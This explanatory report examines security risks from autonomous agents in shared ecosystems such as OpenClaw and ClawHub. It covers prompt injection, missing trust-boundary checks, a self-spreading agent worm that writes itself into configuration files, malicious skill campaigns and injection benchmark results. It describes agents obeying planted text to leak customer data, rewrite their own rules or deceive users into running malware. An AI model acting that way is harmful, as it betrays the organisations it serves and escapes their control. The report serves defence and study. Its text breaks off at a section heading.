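# Risks to organisations from autonomous agents in shared ecosystems without central security

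## What is a shared agent ecosystem, and who is responsible for its security?

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, often without asking a person first. Companies and public bodies run agents on their own systems and with their own permissions. Many of these agents install components written by strangers and exchange messages with other people's agents. A shared agent ecosystem is the set of marketplaces, message channels and platforms that agents with different owners use. Responsibility for its security is split among several parties, none of which covers the whole ecosystem, so an organisation whose agent takes part relies on checks that others may not have made.

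### The parts, in one example

Suppose a freight company wants a weekly report on late deliveries. Its staff set up an agent on a company server and give it a mail account, access to the order database and a login for the document archive. The company is the deploying organisation because the agent acts on its behalf and with its permissions.

To learn how such a report should look, the agent installs a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. In Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things*, for example, an agent consults a PDF-editing skill before it alters a PDF. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a skill by six components: the condition that activates it, its instructions, the constraints on where it applies, the tools it uses, the policy that orders its steps, and the effects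 it should have. The agent loads a skill only when the activation condition fits its current state and goal, whereas a system prompt always applies. A skill also differs from a bare tool, which contains no procedure. The survey's model includes a permission rule, T(skill) ⊆ T(permitted), under which a skill may activate only if the current context allows every tool it declares. The rule protects a company only if the agent software enforces it and the skill's list of declared tools is accurate.

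The agent finds its skill on a marketplace, a public registry from which people or agents download skills. The account that uploaded the skill is the publisher. This skill gets port and weather data from a tool server, a program that offers functions to agents over a network. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic introduced in 2024. The publisher often runs the server too. For example, ClawHub's *RADAAR* listing describes a plugin (a code extension for the agent software) that manages social media accounts through 94 tools and forwards every tool call to the publisher's own MCP server.

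The agent then joins a group chat with the agents of three carriers to ask why shipments are late. A group chat is a channel, meaning any place where agents exchange messages, such as a forum. At the end of the week, the agent writes the report and files it in the archive under the company's login. By then, the model with access to that login has received text from the publisher, the tool server and the three carriers. Each time, the text crossed a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and where somebody should check them.

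An attacker can use these crossings for prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, call the injection direct when the attacker addresses the agent as a user, and indirect when the agent later reads the text in a web page, document or email. They trace the weakness to agent software joining trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single context, where the model often cannot reliably distinguish them. A hostile message in the carriers' chat would be prompt injection. A supply-chain compromise is an attack through a component the victim chose to install, in this case the delivery-report skill. The two overlap because a skill consists largely of instructions, and a malicious skill may contain no code at all.

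### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

The best-documented ecosystem of this kind formed around OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent framework. An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and channels. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and its marketplace is ClawHub.

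At the end of January 2026, public attention turned to Moltbook, a forum where agents post and people watch. Many of its agents ran on OpenClaw. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, Nolan (2026) reported that the site had 1.5 million agent accounts and that the security firm Wiz found only 17,000 people behind them, an average of about 88 accounts each. The site did not check whether accounts were run by agents or simple scripts. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). On 10 March, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

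By 26 August 2026 OpenClaw's code repository had about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks), 81,000 forks (copies for separate development) and more than 80,000 recorded changes. These figures measure interest and programming effort, not the number of running agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) reports that version 2.0 came out on 31 August. It took nearly seven weeks, whereas the project had previously shipped 106 releases in 230 days. OpenClaw credits the new version to 933 contributors, 569 of them newcomers, and it contains roughly half of all the code contributions the project had ever accepted. It also introduced shared sessions, in which several members of a team work with one agent and pass tasks to each other with the context intact. The latest figure for the size of the marketplace, more than 52,700 community-built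 tools, is weak because it comes from an undated product listing, hunted.space's *ClawHub*.

OpenClaw Enterprise followed on 29 September. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, describes it as a platform for managing agents in sensitive environments. It began at OpenAI, and the OpenClaw Foundation now develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. At its launch it had not reached version 1.0, and Lin recommended it for internal pilots. Lin also writes that deployment of persistent agents remains limited and that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. These claims are impressions from user feedback, not survey findings, and they come from a project that offers a solution to the problem it describes. They do suggest that the repository's popularity overstates official use inside companies, but bans don't show how much unofficial use there is.

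Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* describes OpenClaw's once-novel ability to let models act on a large scale as now ubiquitous. The division of control outlined below therefore matters beyond OpenClaw, although the details come from the project's own documents.

### Who controls what

Six parties stand between the person who writes a skill and the action that an agent finally takes.

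| Party | Can check | Can block or recall | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to the models it hosts | Refuse a request; suspend a customer | Agents on rival or local models; most of what happens on the agent's machine |
| Framework maintainer | The framework's code and proposed changes to it | Publish fixes; change defaults; make the installer refuse flagged releases | How each owner has set up an agent, and who sends it messages |
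| Marketplace operator | The files, description and declared permissions of a submitted release | Hold, hide or revoke a release; ban an account | Packages from elsewhere; what a publisher's server sends later; the agent's actions |
| Platform operator | Accounts and posts on its own service | Delete posts; close accounts | What an agent does elsewhere after reading a post |
| Publisher | Its own skill and tool server | Withdraw or replace the skill; change the server's answers | The data and permissions of agents that use the skill, beyond what they send to its server |
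| Deploying organisation | Its agent's permissions, installed skills, logs and network traffic | Uninstall a skill; cancel a login; leave a channel; stop the agent | Who the publisher is; who instructs the other agents in a chat; attacks on other organisations |

Model developers have limited power to oversee agents, even though every decision an agent makes passes through a model. OpenClaw can run on an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, on paid access to a developer's API, or on a model stored on the user's own computer. If a developer suspends a suspicious customer, that customer can connect the same agent, with the same skills, to another model.

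OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out what its maintainers do and do not protect. Each gateway (the program that routes messages to agents and applies the rules on tools) serves one person or one team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. The maintainers write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." With the default settings for a single trusted operator, the agent runs commands on its host machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers describe as intentional. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login check or a sandbox (an isolated environment whose changes do not reach the host machine).

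The freight company's group chat falls outside these terms. Its carriers are separate businesses with their own interests, and the OpenClaw documentation supports group chats only among people who trust each other, with separate gateways and credentials for everyone else. A company can easily miss this, because an ordinary chat invitation doesn't look like a grant of authority. The maintainers can fairly reply that they state the limit openly and that, according to GitHub reports, users complained when they tightened the restrictions on an agent's workspace. They also have limited resources, since OpenClaw says most of the people who handle security reports and review fixes have day jobs.

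ClawHub has more of the powers expected of a security authority. Before downloading a skill, users can see the result of an audit that compares the skill's stated purpose with its contents and the permissions it requests. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a good result does not guarantee that a release is free of risk. Signed-in users can report a listing, and staff can hold, hide or revoke it, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Banning an account cancels its access tokens and hides all its skills, according to ClawHub staff instructions that the website Tessl reproduces. Staff can also permanently remove a single version of a skill and direct users to an earlier safe version if one exists.

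ClawHub is not responsible for maintaining or patching other people's skills. It refers anyone who finds a flaw in a skill to the publisher, who may not want to fix it. Under OpenClaw's *Security* policy, ClawHub does not announce flaws in its own hosted service by default, but it does so when there is evidence of real harm to users or when users need to act. A deploying organisation may therefore never hear of a weakness that ClawHub found and fixed before it caused harm, and cannot use such near misses to judge how far to rely on the marketplace.

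### What "without central security" means

Here, a central authority means a body that can set admission rules, verify identities and revoke access for a whole ecosystem. ClawHub does some of each for its own registry, and the same project maintains the framework, so control is more concentrated than it would be if all six parties were separate. "Without central security" therefore means that, although some parties control parts of the ecosystem, none has powers covering every step from a publisher's upload, through installation and the messages an agent reads, to what the agent does with a company's login.

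Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's checks had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the associated accounts. One of the skills gave financial advice and fetched its list of products from the publisher's server at every use, so the publisher could change what an agent recommended after installation without submitting a new release for ClawHub to examine. Deleting such a listing prevents further downloads, but it does not shut down the server, and none of the moderation measures described in ClawHub's documents removes a copy from a company's machine.

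Identity controls are even weaker. ClawHub can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. Its OpenClaw usage rules forbid publishers to create or rotate accounts to escape a ban, or to inflate downloads and stars. Users consult those numbers when they have no better evidence of who a publisher is. OpenClaw's maintainers had the same problem with their own contributors, some of whom copied other people's proposed code changes to earn trusted-contributor badges.

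The deploying organisation has to cover any security gaps the other parties leave. It has the strongest controls over its own agent but often knows the least about where a skill or message came from.

### Company networks and app stores

In a managed company network, one IT department enrols the machines, issues the accounts, decides which software may run and can disconnect any machine. OpenClaw Enterprise is an attempt to manage agents in a similar way. For the freight company, it would cover the company's own agent, along with that agent's logins and server. Other owners would still control the carriers' agents and the publisher's tool server. The freight company's IT department could refuse to interact with those systems but could not inspect or correct them.

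A phone's app store is the closer comparison because it also distributes software from many strangers. The company that runs a phone's main app store usually also controls the operating system. It reviews apps and their updates, ties each app to a registered developer, and can withdraw an app from the store or, in serious cases, disable copies already on phones. Harmful apps still get through, but the operating system confines each one to its own storage and asks the phone's owner before letting it use the camera or read the contacts.

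ClawHub resembles a phone's app store, but without an operating system that confines what users install. It has audits and bans, as an app store does, and OpenClaw stated in May 2026 that its installer should refuse any release that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined. But users can also install plugins from GitHub, a private registry or a file that someone sends them. The maintainers accept this on principle because users own their machines, and they want to make ClawHub the safer route while leaving the others open. Some phones also allow software from outside the store, but the operating system still confines it.

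Apps and skills differ more after installation. An app runs alongside other apps with its own permissions, whereas a skill runs inside the agent. Unit 42 found no isolation between the skill and the agent, so whoever controls the skill can act through the agent's logged-in accounts. Text that a skill downloads also goes to a model that may act on it, whereas an article downloaded by a news app gains no power over the phone. More thorough review before publication would help only up to a point. Badhe and colleagues class a skill as only partly verifiable before use, while a reviewer can check a fixed workflow or the formal description of a single tool in advance.

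## How does a stranger's text become an action inside an organisation?

An attacker can cause harm through the agent's ordinary operation by putting a hostile message where the agent will read it. This requires no password or flaw in the code. Suppose one of the carriers in the freight company's group chat is dishonest. That carrier's agent answers the question about late shipments and adds a request, worded as a routine procedure, for the company's full customer list.

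### One message, step by step

The message first reaches the gateway, which checks whether the sender may write to this agent. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, warn that weak authentication at this stage can let an unauthorised request pass as a valid user's. The freight company's authentication works but doesn't block the message, because the company agreed to share a chat with the carrier.

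The agent software then puts the owner's instructions, the list of tools, the descriptions of installed skills, the earlier conversation and the new message into the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. If the model treats the carrier's request as part of its job, it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. One call fetches the customer list from the order database, and a second emails the list to the carrier.

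So far the model has only produced text. The framework turns that text into an action by running the tool calls in it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's default configuration runs them based on the model's reasoning alone. The database and the mail server carry out the requests because they arrive with the company's own login. Their logs show an ordinary query and an ordinary email from an authorised account.

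The result of each tool call goes back into the context window, so an attacker can also plant hostile text in what a tool returns, such as the contents of a carrier's tracking page. Xu and Chen call this tool-return injection. Agents on long tasks reuse such results many times.

A chatbot that only writes text might give a wrong answer after reading the carrier's message, but the agent can give away the customer list. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to four properties that are manageable on their own but dangerous in combination: the agent reads untrusted content, continues tasks by itself, loads extensions, and has access to files and credentials. Their paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments.

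### Five trust boundaries and their missing checks

Zhang and colleagues built a self-spreading attack and ran it against unmodified OpenClaw in an isolated network. They name five trust boundaries that the attack exploits, and the default configuration has no check at any of them.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Check missing by default |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Messages, web pages and tool results that enter the context window | Nothing makes the model give a stranger's text less weight than the owner's |
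| Configuration | Files that the framework loads into the system prompt at every session start | Nobody verifies who changed a file or whether its contents are intact |
| Skill | Instructions in a skill that direct the agent to change its own core configuration | No barrier stops a skill from altering files that rank above it |
| Tool | Calls to mail, files, the browser or the command line | No separate permission system applies, and no person confirms the call |
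| Supply chain | Packages that the agent installs from ClawHub | No signature check or sandbox; the package runs with all the agent's privileges |

Two of these boundaries apply to marketplace packages. The supply-chain check should happen at installation, when a signature could show that a package comes unaltered from its publisher. The skill check should happen later, when the installed instructions tell the agent to rewrite the files that govern it. Those files have an implied order of authority, with the agent's character and operating rules first, then skills, then memory. The framework doesn't enforce this order, so text from a skill or memory file can end up in a file with more authority.

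The carrier's message crosses only the context and tool boundaries. A check on tool calls could stop the email even after the message had misled the model. It could also prevent some accidents that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong files because its owner's request was vague.

OpenClaw offers approval lists, file restrictions and sandboxing, but owners have to switch them on. Zhang and colleagues tested a version from March 2026, well before version 2.0. They describe ClawHub's review as automated malware scanning only, but its audits now go further. The table is therefore a better guide to the kinds of check an agent needs than to OpenClaw's current defaults. An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, so the underlying design is not unique to OpenClaw.

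### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Database programmers faced a similar problem and largely solved it. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and databases ran them because the website's software had pasted the typed text into its own query. Software that uses a prepared statement sends the structure of the query first and the typed text separately, so the database treats the text purely as data, whatever it contains.

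Language models have no equivalent. A model receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and every token can influence what it writes next. Developers mark which parts come from the owner, the user or a tool, and train models to prioritise some parts over others. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and the priority is a learned tendency that no software enforces. Attackers can take advantage of that tendency. Xu and Chen describe ChatInject, an attack that exploits the templates used to structure conversations, and PISmith, an attack that finds stronger injections through automated trial and error.

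Training a model to ignore every instruction in outside text would make the agent much less useful. The freight company wants its agent to follow the steps in a skill, act on an email a manager forwards, and take note when a carrier moves its documents to a new site. Whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction depends on who wrote it and what the company would want, and the agent often can't tell either from the wording alone.

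### How much resistance models have gained

Models now resist prompt injection far better than they did a year ago. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack against Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. On a different benchmark, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports attack success rates of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15.

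The security firm Gray Swan ran the newer benchmark, which contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It took the attacks from public competitions like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, choosing those that worked on several models. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the other developers' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not entirely even, because Anthropic's models ran with the company's standard blocking filters, while the public versions of the other models may or may not have had extra protection.

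Scores also depend on which attacks a benchmark contains. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed which filters ran during the test.

A fixed list of attacks is also a poor test of how a model would withstand an attacker who learns from failure. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the common robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the latest models score too well for the results to be informative. It presents an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find further weaknesses. Anthropic uses a similar tool from Gray Swan. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which inspect tool results for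 injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, earlier adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser, 110 scenarios, attacks prepared against an older model | 2.64% | 0%, with a further filter on tool calls |

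Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. It had trained on those same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and they risk being detected each time they try. Those limits are weaker in a shared ecosystem, where an attacker can install the same open-source framework, practise on it in private, and then post one message where thousands of agents will read it.

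All the stronger attacker's successes came from responses by Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter detects a cybersecurity topic. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in that test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack every time. If a company chooses a model for its resistance, a different model may therefore process the hostile text.

A model's resistance to attack in one task is a poor guide to its resistance in another. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had withstood 200 attacks in a coding test, but that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen. Under adaptive attack, Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable when coding than when controlling a screen.

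*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Sol, which are 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Nearly three in every hundred indirect attacks in that test succeeded. The indirect figure applies to skills, web pages and tool results. It can't be compared with Anthropic's numbers because the tests differ.

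These measurements already lag behind the products, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. Attacks succeed less often against better models, but none of these results guarantees that an attack will fail, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An organisation that deploys agents therefore has to plan for some attacks to succeed, and the harm they do depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

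### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records.

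The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly, but it had no way to detect that the compiler was using its own authority to carry out a user's request. A program that does this for a less privileged party is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user could give the compiler a capability for one of their own files but would have none for the billing file.

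The freight company's agent is a deputy with much wider authority than the compiler had. It can email customers in the company's name, read contracts and alter the weekly report. If it also has a shell, a command line on the server, it can run any program its account is allowed to. Restricting only the mail tool would then give little protection, because shell commands can also read files and send data over a network. The agent is also easier to mislead than the compiler. The Tymshare user could influence only where one kind of output went, whereas any passage an agent reads may affect how it uses any of its tools.

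Hardy's remedy is difficult to apply here. The agent would have to carry out the carrier's request with the carrier's permissions, which do not include access to the customer list. To do that, the framework would have to trace each tool call to the passage in the context window that prompted it. A model provides no reliable record of this, because its output depends on the whole context at once. OpenClaw's rule of shared authority removes the need for tracing, but it gives a carrier in the group chat the same authority as an employee.

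### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three conditions an agent must meet before it can leak secrets: it has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The freight company's agent meets all three conditions through its order database, group chat and mail account.

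Removing any one of them closes this route to theft. An agent that reads the chat and sends mail but can't open the database has no customer list to give away. But the weekly report needs both the carriers' explanations and the company's own orders, so an agent that can produce it is also exposed to this kind of theft.

Outward communication is the hardest condition to recognise because it includes much more than email. A reply in the group chat or a request to a website can also carry data out. The RADAAR plugin sends data out in normal use because it forwards every tool call to its publisher's server.

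Willison's test covers theft but not sabotage. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete the archive or falsify delivery times if it follows instructions in a hostile message. Under the broader condition in Anthropic's system card, any agent that can read private data and act for its user is at risk.

### Why an instruction outlasts its message

A chat message normally stops influencing an agent once the session ends and the context window empties. A compromise persists after that point if the agent has copied the hostile instruction into a file that it will read again.

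OpenClaw agents keep such files in a workspace. One sets the agent's character, another sets its operating rules, and others store what it has learned. At the start of each session, the framework loads the files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. An instruction that arrived as a carrier's remark therefore appears in the next session among the owner's own rules. It now carries more authority, and the agent does not reconsider whether it was legitimate.

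Zhang and colleagues examined 90 trials in which their attack had written itself into the file of operating rules. After five restarts, the text was still there in all 90. On average, the agents carried out its instructions after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the attack had arrived. The best time for a model to resist is earlier, when it receives the message with the instruction to edit the file. Across the five models in the study, an average of 23% of attacks failed at that step.

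The stored text does not have to contain the harmful instruction itself. In one version of the attack, it contained an instruction to fetch orders from a web address every time the agent started, so the attacker could change the orders later without contacting the agent again. Disabling the agent's shell would not prevent this, because the agent fetched the orders with its ordinary web-reading tool.

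Memory files rank below the operating rules, but a false note about a carrier's usual procedure can still shape later plans, and it is harder to notice because it looks much like the notes the agent is supposed to keep. Li and colleagues add that logs can preserve an attacker's text and feed it into later sessions. Even if the freight company deletes the original message, removes the carrier from the chat and restarts the agent, the instruction will remain until someone finds the altered file and restores it.

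## How do malicious skills reach organisations?

Malicious skills reach organisations when an employee or the agent itself installs them. This makes them more dependable for attackers than hostile messages, which work only if the agent happens to read them. Employees often install skills without telling the IT department. According to Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory*, which draws on data from the antivirus company's business customers, staff had put hundreds of OpenClaw agents on company machines by early 2026.

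Attackers reach an organisation's agents by publishing a new skill with a false purpose, altering a copy of a popular skill after people have begun to install it, taking over a publisher's account, or offering a hostile tool server. They can also word a skill's listing so that an agent looking for a skill picks theirs.

### ClawHavoc: new skills with a false purpose

In January 2026, ClawHub accepted uploads from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

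The security firm Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked its findings himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders or automatic updaters. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped it. The most worrying for organisations were 17 that offered to connect an agent to Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

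The skills came with professional-looking documentation, 500 to 700 lines long by Antiy's count. The prerequisites section listed a helper program that was actually malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

Researchers describe different ways that malicious skills get their instructions carried out. Koi and Antiy report that users followed the installation instructions themselves. Bitdefender describes an agent that showed the user a false error message and offered the attacker's command as the fix. Unit 42 describes instructions addressed to the agent. Asking a person to approve each of the agent's commands would help only in the Unit 42 case, because the other attacks deceive the person.

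The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Two were working tools for a betting market, with a hidden connection that gave the attacker control of the machine. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent out the file where the agent keeps its keys to paid AI services.

OpenClaw removed most of the malicious skills within days, but on 5 February Antiy found 60 packages from one publisher still available for download. These packages had 14,285 downloads in total.

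### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Other researchers who examined the same marketplace in the same weeks reached very different figures. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17% of the skills it analysed behaved maliciously. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found only 49 "likely malicious" skills.

| Source | Date | Malicious | Out of | Share |
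|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | Hundreds | Not given | About 17% |
| Antiy | Up to 5 February | 1,184 | All packages ever uploaded | None given |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 49 | 2,556 public skills | 1.9% |

The dates explain some of the difference. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 in April. In the two weeks between Koi's counts, the number of malicious skills it had found more than doubled, but their share fell because the marketplace grew faster.

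The counts also cover different sets of packages. Antiy searched ClawHub's upload history, which includes packages that the marketplace had already deleted. Most of the 1,184 malicious packages it counted were not among the 3,498 skills that remained on the site after the clean-up, so dividing one number by the other would wrongly imply that a third of ClawHub was malicious. Even the count for a single publisher depends on the method. By 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from the most active account and found them all malicious. Bitdefender attributed 354 to the same account, and Antiy found 677 in the upload history.

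Definitions matter most when comparing Koi with *ClawdPwned*, which examined a similar number of skills but judged them against a general list of security risks in language-model software. The 49 skills it flagged include a shopping skill that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself. Koi's list of 341 does not include that skill, so the 49 are not simply a subset of it. Snyk (2026), another security firm, reported that 13% of skills contained a critical security flaw, which can include an honest publisher's mistakes. By contrast, *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 (0.16%).

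Copies inflate the totals too. Many ClawHavoc skills were the same package with a few random letters added to the name. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test collection for malware detectors, contains 7,505 malicious skills after duplicates were removed. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports that they fall into 4,575 families, each with a common structure. The collection includes skills that researchers wrote for tests, so neither number measures how many malicious skills are in circulation.

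*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a study by the security company ESET of 900,000 skills from many marketplaces. During the first half of 2026, the number of skills that ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000. The malicious skills make up roughly 0.3% of the total.

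There is good evidence that attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in a few days. The evidence on how likely an organisation is to install one is much weaker, because these percentages all give a malicious skill that nobody downloads the same weight as one that thousands use. Several of the firms also offer tools for checking skills and have a commercial interest in alarming figures.

### Skills that need no malware

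After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began to screen uploads with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 divides the five malicious skills that these checks failed to block between February and May into three classes:

- Two were infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other secrets. They posed as assistants for traders and used the same false-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, with a new server behind it.
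- One delivered Atomic Stealer from the original campaign's server but had a file built to defeat the scanners.
- Two made money through the agent's normal behaviour and installed no malware at all.

Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so the five cases show which kinds of attack got through but not how common they were.

One of the two skills without malware was the financial adviser that fetched its product list from the publisher's server. It targeted users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each of the roughly 60 products on the list had a referral link, which pays a commission to whoever supplied it, and the skill instructed the agent to always use those links. Users who asked for a comparison of banks or brokers received what looked like expert advice, but the publisher had chosen the options and profited from the choice.

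Referral links are common on honest comparison websites, but here the publisher hid its interest behind an agent that appeared neutral. An agent that chooses suppliers for a company could be steered in the same way. The company would lose money through a worse contract, and its security software would have no malicious program to detect.

The other skill drew agents into a scheme to sell a meme token, a cryptocurrency with little value beyond its popularity. It worked in four steps:

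1. Each agent that had the skill sent cryptocurrency to a wallet that the operator controlled.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought the new token at its lowest price, before allocating any to them.
3. The token went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
4. The operator could then sell at the higher price and leave the later buyers with the loss.

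Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme, which means driving up a price to sell to later buyers. It does not report how many agents took part or how much they paid. The scheme depends on agents that can spend money without approval. The freight company's agent has no wallet, so it could not have contributed, but an agent with a company payment card might be drawn into a similar scheme. The company could then lose money and face legal trouble, because its agent would have helped mislead other investors.

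### A clean copy that turns hostile

An attacker can exploit a popular skill's reputation by publishing a copy that is harmless at first. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents such a case on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The target was Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish skills for it.

On 2 July 2026, the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name close to the real project's and copied the whole project into it. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. At that point, one of them already showed 2,264 installs, and all the skill files were still clean. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide, and the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list. They stayed available until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, removed them within 12 hours of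 a report from Zenity Labs.

An agent using one of these skills would see descriptions of ordinary tasks. If it needed to install Paperclip, the skill sent it to the setup guide, which listed the attacker's version as the only supported one. An agent that followed the guide ran a program that searched up to 127 places on the machine for secrets, including login keys, cloud accounts and database passwords. Software developers and the servers that build their software use these credentials, so a single infected machine could give the attacker access to much of a company's infrastructure.

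The same attacker also published two packages with similar malware on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained on their registry for three weeks after they turned malicious. This suggests that PyPI had more people and tools watching for this kind of attack, though one case does not establish a general difference between the registries.

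By the time of the removal, the family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put this number in its headline as downloads. It is not a number of victims, for several reasons:

- Vercel counts installs, so a person or an automated system that installs a skill ten times adds ten.
- The total adds up the counters of several skills from the same repository. Individual counters stood near 300,000, which would fit users installing the six or so skills as a set.
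- Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July received clean files at that point.
- The setup guide did harm only if an agent opened it and followed it, or if someone installed the attacker's version of Paperclip by another path.

Zenity Labs states that it does not know how many people the attack harmed. The download count is still useful as a sign of visibility, because a high count and a place on the trending list make a skill look safe to the next user. However, it cannot be compared with figures from every marketplace. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings, notes that ClawHub displays downloads while another marketplace, SkillsMP, displays stars.

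Removing the skills from the registry did not clean the machines that already had them, and Zenity Labs warns that copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories. An organisation that had reviewed the skill on 5 July would have approved harmless files. To stay protected, it would have had to keep that exact version or review every change.

### Hijacked publisher accounts

An attacker who takes over an established account gets its age and history, and perhaps users who already trust its updates. This is the least documented route on ClawHub. Bitdefender identified 14 accounts that had uploaded malicious skills and concluded that attackers had taken over several of them from legitimate GitHub users. Its clearest example was an account created in 2016 that had published both clean and malicious skills.

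That pattern is suggestive, but Bitdefender does not report confirmation from the owner. A publisher could also have turned dishonest or passed on someone else's malicious skill without checking it. The result is the same for the organisation that installs the skill. Checking that a release comes from the usual account protects against impostors but not against a thief who has the account's password.

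Impersonation is cheaper than theft. Another of the 14 accounts had a name that differed by one letter from that of a legitimate user.

### A hostile tool server

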